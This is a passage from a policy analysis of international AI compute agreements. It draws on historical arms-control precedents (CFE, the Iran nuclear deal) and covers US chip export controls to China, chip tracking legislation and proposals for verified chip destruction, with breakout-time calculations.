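New talks began in 1989 and needed less than two years. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) gave the two alliances the same limits on five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years* gives the declared holdings and the required cuts:

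| Equipment | NATO held | Warsaw Pact held | Limit for each | NATO's cut | Warsaw Pact's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 25,091 | 33,191 | 20,000 | 5,949 | 13,191 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 34,453 | 42,949 | 30,000 | 4,631 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,620 | 26,953 | 20,000 | 2,334 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,939 | 8,372 | 6,800 | 0 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,736 | 1,701 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
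| Total | 87,839 | 113,166 | 78,800 | 12,914 | 34,665 |

Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the Warsaw Pact had to cut 31 percent of its declared equipment and NATO 15 percent. Even the 15 percent overstates NATO's sacrifice, because most of that equipment had belonged to East Germany, which had joined West Germany a few weeks before the signing. The United States met its own limits largely by passing newer equipment to allies, who could then scrap older models. It also paid contractors to destroy several hundred surplus M-47 tanks, a design from the early 1950s.

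Political changes led the Warsaw Pact to accept in 1990 what it had refused since 1973. Its communist governments were falling, Soviet troops were already leaving Eastern Europe, and the Soviet economy was in crisis. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* says the outcome would have been inconceivable had the Cold War not been near its end. Economic pressure kept shrinking the armies afterward, and Russia, Poland and Ukraine cut more than the treaty required. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most of the reasons for the troop reductions lay outside the treaty.

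Before the signing, the Soviet Union also reduced the cuts it would have to make by moving more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Soviet tanks in Europe had fallen from 41,580 to about 24,900, so about 16,700 tanks would not be subject to the treaty's rules on destruction. A Senate committee report, *The CFE Treaty*, noted that officials had expected the Soviet Union to destroy about 100,000 pieces of equipment. It was required to destroy about 23,000.

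When the governments exchanged data in November 1990, American officials thought the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. The Soviet Union had also transferred three army divisions to the navy and argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. The number of sites open to inspection dropped from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. Ratification stalled until June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval equipment and promised to destroy at least 14,500 of the items it had moved east. NATO could inspect all the destruction in Europe but had to rely on satellites east of the Urals.

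A chip agreement with a geographical boundary would invite the same maneuver, with worse results. Moving tanks beyond the Urals still slowed a surprise attack, because they would take time to return to central Europe. But a company can use chips in another country over a network, so moving them abroad before the baseline date would remove them from the count without lengthening breakout time.

The treaty still achieved much of its purpose. By November 1995 the parties had destroyed, converted or decommissioned 50,170 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists, although six states had not fully complied. American inspectors took part in more than 560 inspections between July 1992 and March 1996. The collapse of the Soviet Union complicated the accounting because eight new states had to divide the Soviet obligations, and their first declarations fell 1,789 tanks short of the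 Soviet commitment.

Russia broke the CFE treaty's limits on forces near its northern and southern borders in 1995. The other parties responded by shrinking the restricted areas and giving Russia three more years to comply, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996) reported. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended theirs.

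### Centrifuges: the Iran nuclear deal, 2015

The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers is the closest precedent for an agreement on breakout margins, because its negotiators worked toward a target breakout time. Before the deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months, and they wanted a year.

Enrichment uses fast-spinning centrifuges to separate the uranium useful in reactors and bombs from the more common kind. Breakout time depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges and the amount of partly enriched uranium available to feed them, just as an AI breakout depends on the number and speed of the chips and the models a state already has. The deal therefore restricted both centrifuges and enriched uranium. Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which only 5,060 could enrich uranium. It shipped about 11 tonnes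 of low-enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67 percent, compared with the roughly 90 percent typically used in weapons.

If we assume, for illustration, that the other parties needed a month to detect a breakout and five more to respond, Iran's margin would have been negative by three or four months before the deal and positive by six months after it. These estimates leave out the time needed to turn the uranium into a usable weapon.

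The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit Iran's enrichment plants daily. It also monitored uranium mines and mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have needed a secret supply chain. If Iran objected to an inspection at an undeclared site, the deal's dispute procedure allowed up to 24 days before Iran had to grant access.

Iran was the only party to accept limits on its own nuclear program. In return, it regained the oil sales, frozen assets and access to international banking it had lost to sanctions, and the other powers accepted that it would continue to enrich uranium. If Iran broke its commitments, any of the powers could start a process to restore the UN sanctions.

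In May 2018 the United States left the deal and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram cap in July 2019, then began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. By June 2025, just before Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Its total stockpile was more than 40 times the agreed limit, and American officials had been estimating its breakout time at a week or two. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of UN sanctions, and the deal ended in October 2025.

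Iran could recover this quickly partly because it had stored its surplus centrifuges under IAEA seal instead of destroying them. It had sent away most of its uranium but kept the machines and expertise to make more. Storage made the deal easier for Iran to accept because it offered some protection if the other side left. But the year of breakout time lasted only as long as Iran chose to keep the machines idle. Storing chips in a sealed warehouse would involve the same trade-off, except that the chips would become outdated over time.

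### Why the states that gave up more agreed

**The states that accepted deeper cuts expected their lead to shrink anyway.** The American naval lead of 1921 existed largely as unfinished ships, which Congress was reluctant to fund. The Soviet advantage in medium-range missiles became less useful once NATO deployed its own, and the Warsaw Pct's advantage in tanks was disappearing as the alliance broke up. In the naval talks that failed in 1936, by contrast, Britain and the United States expected to win an arms race, so the prospect of one gave them little reason to grant Japan parity. A state that expects to stay far ahead in chips would have a similar reason to refuse deep cuts.

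**The race was expensive.** Money influenced the American and Japanese decisions in 1922 and contributed to the Soviet decisions in 1987 and 1990. All the weapons in these treaties cost money to build and maintain, so destroying them freed part of the budget. Iran's expense came instead from sanctions, which the other powers could lift with a signature and restore just as easily.

**The side that accepted tighter limits received something else in return.** Japan got limits on bases, and Iran got sanctions relief. In the INF talks, Gorbachev also wanted West Germany to give up 72 older missiles that carried American warheads. The United States refused to include another country's missiles in the treaty, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately to dismantle them if the two superpowers destroyed theirs. Such compensation can make unequal numbers acceptable, but it can end while the limits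 are still in force, as Iran's sanctions relief did in 2018.

Inspection rights are a weaker explanation for the deeper cuts, because they mostly benefited the side that cut less. The United States had proposed on-site inspections for more than 30 years before the INF Treaty. Soviet inspectors also gained access to American bases, but American officials learned more because the Soviet Union was more secretive. With chips, the United States would make the larger cut and would also have more to learn, since public records reveal much less about China's stock than about the American stock. Inspection could therefore be part of what the United States gets in return for a deeper cut, which it never was for the Soviet Union.

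### How chips differ from ships and missiles

A chip in a data center earns its owner money, unlike a battleship in port, which costs money to keep. Dividing CoreWeave's 2025 revenue by the average size of its fleet that year gives very roughly $10,000 per H100e. In the earlier two-state example, State A had to give up about 5.2 million H100e to make its margin positive. At CoreWeave's rate, those chips would have earned about $52 billion a year. This is a rough guide to the cost, since rental prices would rise as chips became scarce and some of the loss would become extra profit for the owners of the remaining chips.

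AI chips also differ from navies and armies in who owns them. Navies and armies belonged to the governments that signed the treaties, so a government could order a ship sunk. Most American AI chips belong to a few large companies with shareholders and customers. The US government would have to force these companies to give up chips, pay them, or both, and they would have good reason to lobby against the treaty before it was ratified.

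Chips age much faster than warships. The Washington treaty allowed a country to replace a battleship after 20 years, whereas Epoch AI assumes that an AI chip lasts three to six years. Giving up chips is therefore a smaller sacrifice, since many would soon have been retired. But new chips would quickly replace the destroyed ones. Nvidia's expected shipments for 2026 exceed the world's stock at the end of 2025, so an agreement that destroyed half of all chips and left the factories running might set the stock back by less than a year. The CFE Treaty could leave tank production unrestricted because tanks accumulate slowly. A chip agreement would need terms closer to those of the INF Treaty, which banned new production and put inspectors at factory gates.

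Because chips age fast, the choice of unit also matters. If an agreement counted individual chips, a state could meet its quota by scrapping its oldest hardware, much as the United States destroyed its M-47 tanks. China could get credit for a huge cut by scrapping its H20s, although each has only a fraction of an H100's computing power. Counting in H100-equivalents (H100e) would prevent this, but the parties would have to agree on a conversion rate for every new model.

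The hardest difference to work around is that the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work. An SS-20 missile was illegal wherever it was, and inspectors could identify one by measuring it. Iran's centrifuges are a better comparison, because they could produce reactor fuel or bomb material. But inspectors could check the 3.67 percent enrichment limit by sampling the uranium, and there is no equivalent test for chips. An agreement must therefore either reduce the number of chips, which also reduces medical research, customer service and all their other uses, or let inspectors observe what the chips do, which exposes commercial and military secrets.

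## US limits on chip sales to China

No government has agreed to limit its own AI chips, but since October 2022 the United States has limited the chips that China can buy. These export controls are the closest existing thing to an asymmetric cap on AI chips. Unlike the arms treaties, they were imposed by the country with more chips on the country with fewer, and they don't limit the American stock. In the running example, they lengthen China's breakout time and leave the American one at 19 days.

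### From a ban to a quota

Until 2022, the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, AI Frontiers, 2026). The Biden administration then set out to keep "as large of a lead as possible," in the words of its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of chips above a performance threshold, which it later lowered. It also restricted the machines that make such chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on the policy at the White House, explains in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that the rules also cover chips designed by foreign companies, because every advanced chip factory needs American technology.

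Limiting the performance of each chip does not limit the total computing power that China can buy. After Washington tightened its rules in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to comply, and Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of another Nvidia product weak enough to export, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

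The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to a true cap. It would have limited the total computing power most countries could import, while exempting close allies and continuing to exclude China. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, so the country caps never affected sales.

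In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an older chip with the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. Each H200 therefore counts as one H100e. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that the Commerce Department set in January 2026:

- Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers for use at home.
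- Exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Buyers must follow compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

The tariff works as a revenue share, so the government that enforces the cap earns more when companies sell right up to it.

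Chinese companies could still rent more advanced chips abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires exporters to get a license to supply any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s, counted across linked data centers. A site just under the limit would take over a thousand years to complete the example's training run. Chinese companies would need about 1,600 such sites, all unlinked, to replace the 1.2 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates they rent.

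Congress may tighten US limits further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict more of the machines China needs to make its own chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track the chips they export.

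### What has reached China

Sales have stayed far below the ceiling, largely because of Chinese import restrictions. Nvidia planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), but none had arrived by late that month. In November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Chinese authorities would not approve large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, CNA reports.

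Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On November 17, the company said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

Beijing had done much the same with the H20. Washington blocked sales of that chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but Chinese officials then told companies to stop buying it. That left Nvidia with unused parts for an order of about 700,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

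Chinese companies want H200s. They reportedly ordered more than 2 million, and by late October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on China's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. The Chinese government is more worried about depending on an American supplier. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should run the finished models mainly on Chinese chips.

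A customs decision in Beijing can change China's breakout time as much as a rule made in Washington. At the start of 2026, China had the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s, including smuggled chips. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, China's breakout time would fall from 161 days to 121. American export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China, and a count of chips only on the mainland would miss these H200s.

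China also makes its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026. If no older chips wore out, that output alone would cut China's breakout time from 161 days to 108. The United States can slow the growth of China's stock by limiting sales, but it can't stop that growth, and offering more chips won't add to the stock if Beijing refuses to buy them.

### Setting sales by a target ratio

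Phillips-Robins and Tan propose setting a target for the American advantage in total computing power and adjusting chip sales to maintain it. They estimate the United States now has 9 to 12 times as much computing power as China. They would also stop tying the quality of exported chips to the American frontier, and instead let Nvidia sell only chips about as good as the best ones China makes in large numbers. The H200 would not qualify, because it has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C.

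They think the current 2-to-1 limit is probably too generous and that a target of 8 or 9 to 1 would still allow significant exports. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to permit sales only while the American advantage is at least 10 to 1.

The 2-to-1 limit compares sales of particular older chips, whereas the other ratios compare each country's total computing power. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the limit could allow up to 2 million H200 sales. Adding those to China's 1.8 million H100e would leave the United States with about four times as much computing power as China and cut China's breakout time to 76 days. The totals would approach 2 to 1 only if Washington applied the same limit to newer chips and Chinese companies bought all they could for years.

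The table shows what each ratio would mean if it applied to total chip stocks. The calculations are based on the 15.6 million H100e that seven large American companies owned at the end of 2025, the same training run as before and a 60-day response. China's breakout time is the American time of 18.5 days multiplied by the ratio.

| US stock to China's stock | China's stock (H100e) | China's breakout time (days) | China's margin (days) | China's margin if both stocks double (days) |
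|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 1 | 1.3 million | 223 | +163 | +51 |
| 10 to 1 | 1.56 million | 185 | +125 | +33 |
| 9 to 1 | 1.73 million | 167 | +107 | +23 |
| 8 to 1 | 1.95 million | 148 | +88 | +14 |
| 2 to 1 | 7.8 million | 37 | −23 | −41 |
| 1 to 1 | 15.6 million | 19 | −41 | −51 |

China's margin is clearly positive under both Moolenaar's ratio and the loosest one that Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest, and differs by only 37 days between them. It is negative at 2 to 1 and, with today's American stock, changes sign at about 3.2 to 1. The American margin is −41 days in every row until the stocks double, when it falls to −51 days.

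As the last column shows, a fixed ratio preserves the American lead but not the time available to stop a Chinese breakout, because China's permitted stock grows along with the American one. At 8 to 1, China's margin would disappear once the American stock passed 39 million H100e, and at 10 to 1 once it passed 48 million. At the rate Nvidia is shipping chips, American companies could reach 39 million in 2027. To keep the margin positive, Washington would have to keep raising the ratio or cap China's stock at a fixed number.

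A ratio also requires agreement on which chips to count. If officials count only official purchases and Chinese-made chips, the current ratio is about 14 to 1, and a 10-to-1 target leaves room for 460,000 more H200s. If they add the median estimate for smuggled chips, the ratio falls below 9 to 1, and China is already 240,000 H100e over the limit. Adding rented chips as well brings the ratio below 6 to 1.

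Moolenaar proposes having American intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies aren't set up for this kind of commercial analysis, and that one bad estimate would lead the government to wrongly approve or block a year of orders. They advise deciding first which mistake would do more harm and choosing the ratio accordingly. For breakout margins, selling too many chips is worse, because the government can approve a delayed order later but can't recall chips that have already been sold.

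Tying the US limit on chip quality to the quality of Chinese chips could also create an awkward incentive. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that if Washington relaxes its limits whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing can get both better domestic chips and the right to buy better American ones by supporting its own chipmakers.

### Would it be safer to let China catch up?

The Trump administration defends allowing chip sales to China mainly on the commercial grounds that they bring in revenue and take customers from Huawei. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) supports the looser policy on the premise that AI progress has plateaued, which newer models have since contradicted. Neither argument depends on an agreement to limit AI.

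A better argument for leveling up is that it could be a step toward such an agreement. A country that is far behind has less to fear from its own AI program, which is further from the forbidden capability, and more to lose from a deal that would keep it permanently in second place. It would also have little ability to respond if the leader broke out. If China had as many chips as the United States, it could answer an American breakout with its own and would face an even race if the agreement collapsed, so it might find signing less risky. Lifting the controls might also restore some of the trust that four years of restrictions have damaged.

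But raising China's stock from 1.8 million H100e to 15.6 million would cut its breakout time from 161 days to 19 without lengthening the US breakout time. As in the two-state example, both countries could then complete a breakout before anyone stopped them.

The choice again depends on whether the other side can stop a violator or can only race. In a race, equal chip stocks protect a country from falling behind, but they don't protect anyone from the forbidden capability, which would arrive sooner. Leveling up therefore appeals most to someone who worries mainly about which country develops the capability first. An agreement to ban the capability for everyone makes sense mainly if there are other worries too.

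Sales are also hard to undo. Washington can stop new ones in a day, but chips already in China keep working for years. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the Chinese company DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the 2023 rules. McGuire likewise expects an export cutoff to take a few years to have its full effect. He says an American cloud company could switch off rented chips immediately if it knew which customers were Chinese. Renting would therefore be a more reversible way to level up, but the November 2026 rule restricts it.

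Leveling down would also remove China's fear of permanent inferiority. If both countries had 1.8 million H100e, each would have a breakout time of 161 days and a margin of +101 days. This would be difficult for the United States, which would have to give up 88 percent of its 15.6 million H100e while China gave up none.

A compromise could combine the two. If both countries settled on 3 million H100e, the United States would give up about 81 percent of its stock, and China could add 1.2 million, which its government could present at home as a gain. Both countries would have a breakout time of 96 days and a margin of +36 days. China's margin would be smaller than it is now, but the American one would no longer be negative. If China received its extra chips before the United States made its cuts, China's breakout time would shrink while the American one stayed at 19 days.

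### Export controls as leverage

Supporters of the controls argue that China is more likely to accept an agreement if the alternative is a race it expects to lose. On this view, the United States should offer chips only in exchange for Chinese commitments. The INF Treaty offers some support, since the Soviet Union accepted zero missiles only after NATO had deployed its own. But a large lead in chips could also make Washington as reluctant to concede as Britain and the United States were in the naval talks of 1936.

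Washington has already used chip controls as a bargaining tool, but to obtain minerals. Rhodium Group distinguishes controls meant to hold back China's chip industry, such as those on chipmaking machines, from controls that negotiators can trade away. After the ban on H20 chip sales to China ended in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the US had lifted it in exchange for access to Chinese rare earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no such trade. Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip, so the concession may have been worth less to China's government than Washington assumed.

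Chipmaking machines would probably be worth more to China, because they would let it expand its own production. That would also make them the hardest concession to take back.

China also has leverage. After Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A suspended Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to return that month unless Beijing extended the suspension. This mutual leverage may help explain why Washington has tightened and loosened its controls so often.

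The controls may also have made cooperation harder. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for CFR, argued that the United States might have recruited China in 2022 to help keep powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that the Biden administration had considered joint management and judged it much riskier than a large American lead. He said Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. On a recent visit to China, Mallaby had found academics and company leaders openly debating how to keep AI under human control. His impressions are evidence that a conversation is possible, but not much evidence of what terms Beijing would have accepted.

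### Tracking exported chips

Limits on sales have little effect if buyers can resell or smuggle the chips. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) describes three options: inspections, sworn statements from companies, and a location signal that a processor sends when it connects to a network. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found the signal to be the cheapest option, and that MIT Technology Review considers it the hardest to evade.

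There has been disagreement about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But Eastland reports that the company has since said it will require smaller cloud providers outside the United States to install software that can track the location of its processors for government audits.

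Inspection details would also matter. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" visits but doesn't require them to be unannounced. A company that knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived, or borrow others to make up the number. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the tracking requirement.

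The Chip Security Act would help officials locate a diverted processor but would not let them disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before it could operate. If the mechanism resisted tampering, it could reduce the time needed both to detect a breakout and to respond to it. Neither bill would apply to the chips that Huawei makes.

Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show how it is used. Researchers have looked for evidence of use in finished models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that they were trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China. Such patterns could identify the type of chip but not its location, and Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips abroad.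 The method also requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. These developers had published their weights, but a government attempting a secret breakout would have no reason to do so.

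## Proposals to destroy a share of each side's chips

Export controls limit what one side can buy but don't reduce the chips it already has. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed that the United States and China agree to each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reaches a certain level of capability. He made the proposal in a short online post responding to the common claim that a US-China deal to slow AI would be too hard to verify. He referred readers to a related post, "Cull the GPUs," by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*.

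Greenblatt concedes that a well-run comprehensive deal would be better, because the chips could go on doing safety research and ordinary commercial work. But inspectors would have to tell whether a running chip was advancing AI capabilities, which is hard. They can easily check that a chip has been destroyed, and they don't have to monitor it afterward. Kokotajlo himself now argues for a broader deal, which he considers the least bad plan he knows of. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it as a verified slowdown with radical transparency.

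Destroying chips has another advantage if the agreement takes effect late. Scher and colleagues point out that a ban on large training runs is enough only until someone trains a dangerous model. After that, the rules must also cover running the model, which would require more invasive inspection. Destroying chips reduces the capacity for both training and running models, and inspectors don't need to know which of the two a chip was used for.

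Greenblatt left open what fraction of the chips to destroy and what level of AI capability should trigger the destruction. Waiting for a trigger lets the chips' owners keep earning money from them, but both governments would have to agree that AI had reached that level, and the company with the leading model might be the only one to know. Dangerous capabilities are also hard to predict, so a trigger that seems cautious could come too late.

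### Verifying the cuts

The two governments would first need to agree on a baseline count. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which owners report every chip and its location to a central regulator and update the entry when a chip is sold. Outsiders know much more about who owns the chips than about where they are. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a named company, but the data centers it has identified hold only 15 percent of the total.

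Inspectors would then check the registry against real hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they could pick serial numbers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. If 5 percent of the registered chips were missing or fake, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. If only 1 percent were, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. These sample sizes hardly change with the size of the stock. However, sampling can catch only false entries, because unregistered chips have no serial numbers on the list.

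The chips also have to be genuine, a concern that experts on nuclear disarmament have had about warheads for decades. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), a state could dismantle "hoax objects" and keep its real warheads in a secret reserve. Tests to authenticate warheads have stayed out of practical use for more than fifty years for fear that they might reveal a warhead's design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that past treaties between Washington and Moscow therefore focused on verifying the destruction of missiles and bombers instead of the warheads.

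Most AI chips would be easier to test than warheads. Both countries already own Nvidia chips, so an inspector could run a standard calculation on one and compare its speed with that of a known sample. This test would expose an H20 relabeled as an H200. It would also expose a chip that had already failed, which a state might otherwise destroy for credit. Inspecting the chips Google designs itself would be more sensitive, because Google may not want Chinese engineers handling them.

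Destroying the chips is the simplest step. Baker suggests "elimination facilities" where inspectors watch a specified procedure and cameras keep recording when the inspectors are away, to guard against false reports that chips have been melted. Seals and cameras would also have to cover the trip from the data center, so that nobody could swap the chips after the test. The procedure should destroy the memory along with the processor, since high-bandwidth memory is scarce and a chipmaker might be able to reuse it.

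After the cut, each side would need to check that the other wasn't buying or making replacements. Without limits on production, an equal cut would soon become very unequal, because American companies could replace their chips much faster than China could. David Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American output in 2026 will be equivalent to about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei's to between 62,000 and 160,000. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, that is about 17 million H100e for the United States and at most 400,000 for Huawei. If both countries destroyed 90 percent of their chips, American companies could replace their losses in about ten months by buying the whole American output. China would need at least four years on these figures, or just under two on Epoch AI's higher estimate for Huawei.

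The effects of destroying chips would last much longer if production were also limited. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries decommissioned their chips and the chip supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. But their draft agreement keeps existing chips in use, mainly to preserve the benefits of today's AI.

Testing chips, destroying them and watching the main factories are all manageable if both governments cooperate. Even if all three succeed, a state could still keep chips that it left out of the baseline.

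### How a small miscount grows

Greenblatt thinks that intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock of chips to within 5 percent, and that this would be good enough for a minimal deal. He doesn't expect either country to start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records should be available. During the negotiations, governments could improve the estimate by proving how many chips they have.

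A commenter on Greenblatt's post was less confident, noting that SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differed by 50 percent on how many chips Huawei would make in 2025. The commenter also thought China could reasonably distrust American manufacturers' records. Greenblatt's 5 percent figure seems plausible for the American stock, because a few large companies own most of the chips. It is optimistic for China, because smugglers have already falsified some of the records he relies on.

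The commenter also worked out why a small error matters. Suppose a state must destroy 90 percent of its chips, but the other side has missed 5 percent of them. The state keeps the 10 percent it is allowed plus the 5 percent nobody counted. It ends up with 15 percent of its original stock, half as much again as the agreement intended. (If the state applied the 90 percent cut only to the chips that were counted, it would keep 14.5 percent.)

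Deeper cuts make this worse. Suppose a state with 10 million H100e agrees to go down to 200,000. A 5 percent miscount hides 500,000 chips, two and a half times its whole allowance, and leaves it with 700,000 instead of 200,000. Before the cut, those 500,000 chips hardly mattered, because they were a twentieth of what the state had. In general:

actual stock ÷ permitted stock = 1 + (hidden stock ÷ permitted stock)

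The hidden stock stays the same size while the permitted stock shrinks, so the lower the permitted level, the more a hidden stock matters.

With the example's training run of 1e28 FLOP, an honest state with 200,000 H100e would need 1,447 days and a cheater with 700,000 would need 413. If the others need 60 days to detect and respond, even the cheater's margin is almost a year. But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, the honest state would need 161 days and have a margin of 101 days, while the cheater would need 46 days and have a margin of −14 days.

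A hidden stock might also take longer to find than a violation at a known site. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft treaty published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, gives similar estimates: data centers with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find, and it is unclear how easy it is to find those with 1,000. A state could spread 500,000 H100e over a little more than 50 sites, each just below the satellite limit. Training one model across that many sites would be slower than the formula assumes, so 413 days is closer to the worst case than to a prediction.

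More inspections would help only if inspectors knew where to go. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). That many visits would cover about 9 million H100e at data centers as big as the one in Abilene, Texas, but only 18,000 chips at sites with 1,000 chips each.

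### Equal percentages or equal end points

Negotiators could cut both chip stocks by the same percentage or reduce them to the same level. In the two-state example, cutting both stocks by 90 percent left State B much further behind if the agreement collapsed. The choice also affects how much damage a miscount does.

The table assumes a 5 percent miscount for each state. State A starts with 10 million H100e and hides 500,000, while State B starts with 2 million and hides 100,000.

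| Agreement | State | Permitted stock (H100e) | Actual stock (H100e) | Actual ÷ permitted | Breakout time if honest (days) | Actual breakout time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cut by both | A | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 | 289 | 193 |
| 90% cut by both | B | 200,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 | 1,447 | 965 |
| 1 million each | A | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 | 289 | 193 |
| 1 million each | B | 1 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 | 289 | 263 |
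| 200,000 each | A | 200,000 | 700,000 | 3.5 | 1,447 | 413 |
| 200,000 each | B | 200,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 | 1,447 | 965 |

On these numbers, a miscount distorts the ratio less under equal percentages than under an equal end point. With equal percentages, the miscount multiplies both stocks by 1.5, so the ratio stays at five to one. With an end point of 200,000 chips each, which the negotiators chose to make the two states equal, State A actually has more than twice as many chips as State B.

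The real stocks give the opposite result, because the Chinese count is much less certain. Suppose the two governments agree on baselines of 15.6 million H100e for the United States and 1.8 million for China, but the true American stock is 5 percent higher and the true Chinese stock is 2.7 million, the top of the earlier range. The United States would then have hidden 780,000 H100e and China 900,000.

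After a 90 percent cut, the United States would have 2.34 million H100e instead of 1.56 million. China would have 1.08 million instead of 180,000, six times its allowance. Its breakout time would fall from 1,608 days to 268. With an equal end point of 1 million, the United States would have 1.78 million and China 1.9 million, both well over the limit but still roughly equal.

Equal percentage cuts work better when the errors are proportional to the stocks, and equal end points work better when the errors are about the same number of chips on both sides. Public information about the two countries fits the second case better, which favors equal end points, although they require far larger American cuts.

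### Cutting in stages

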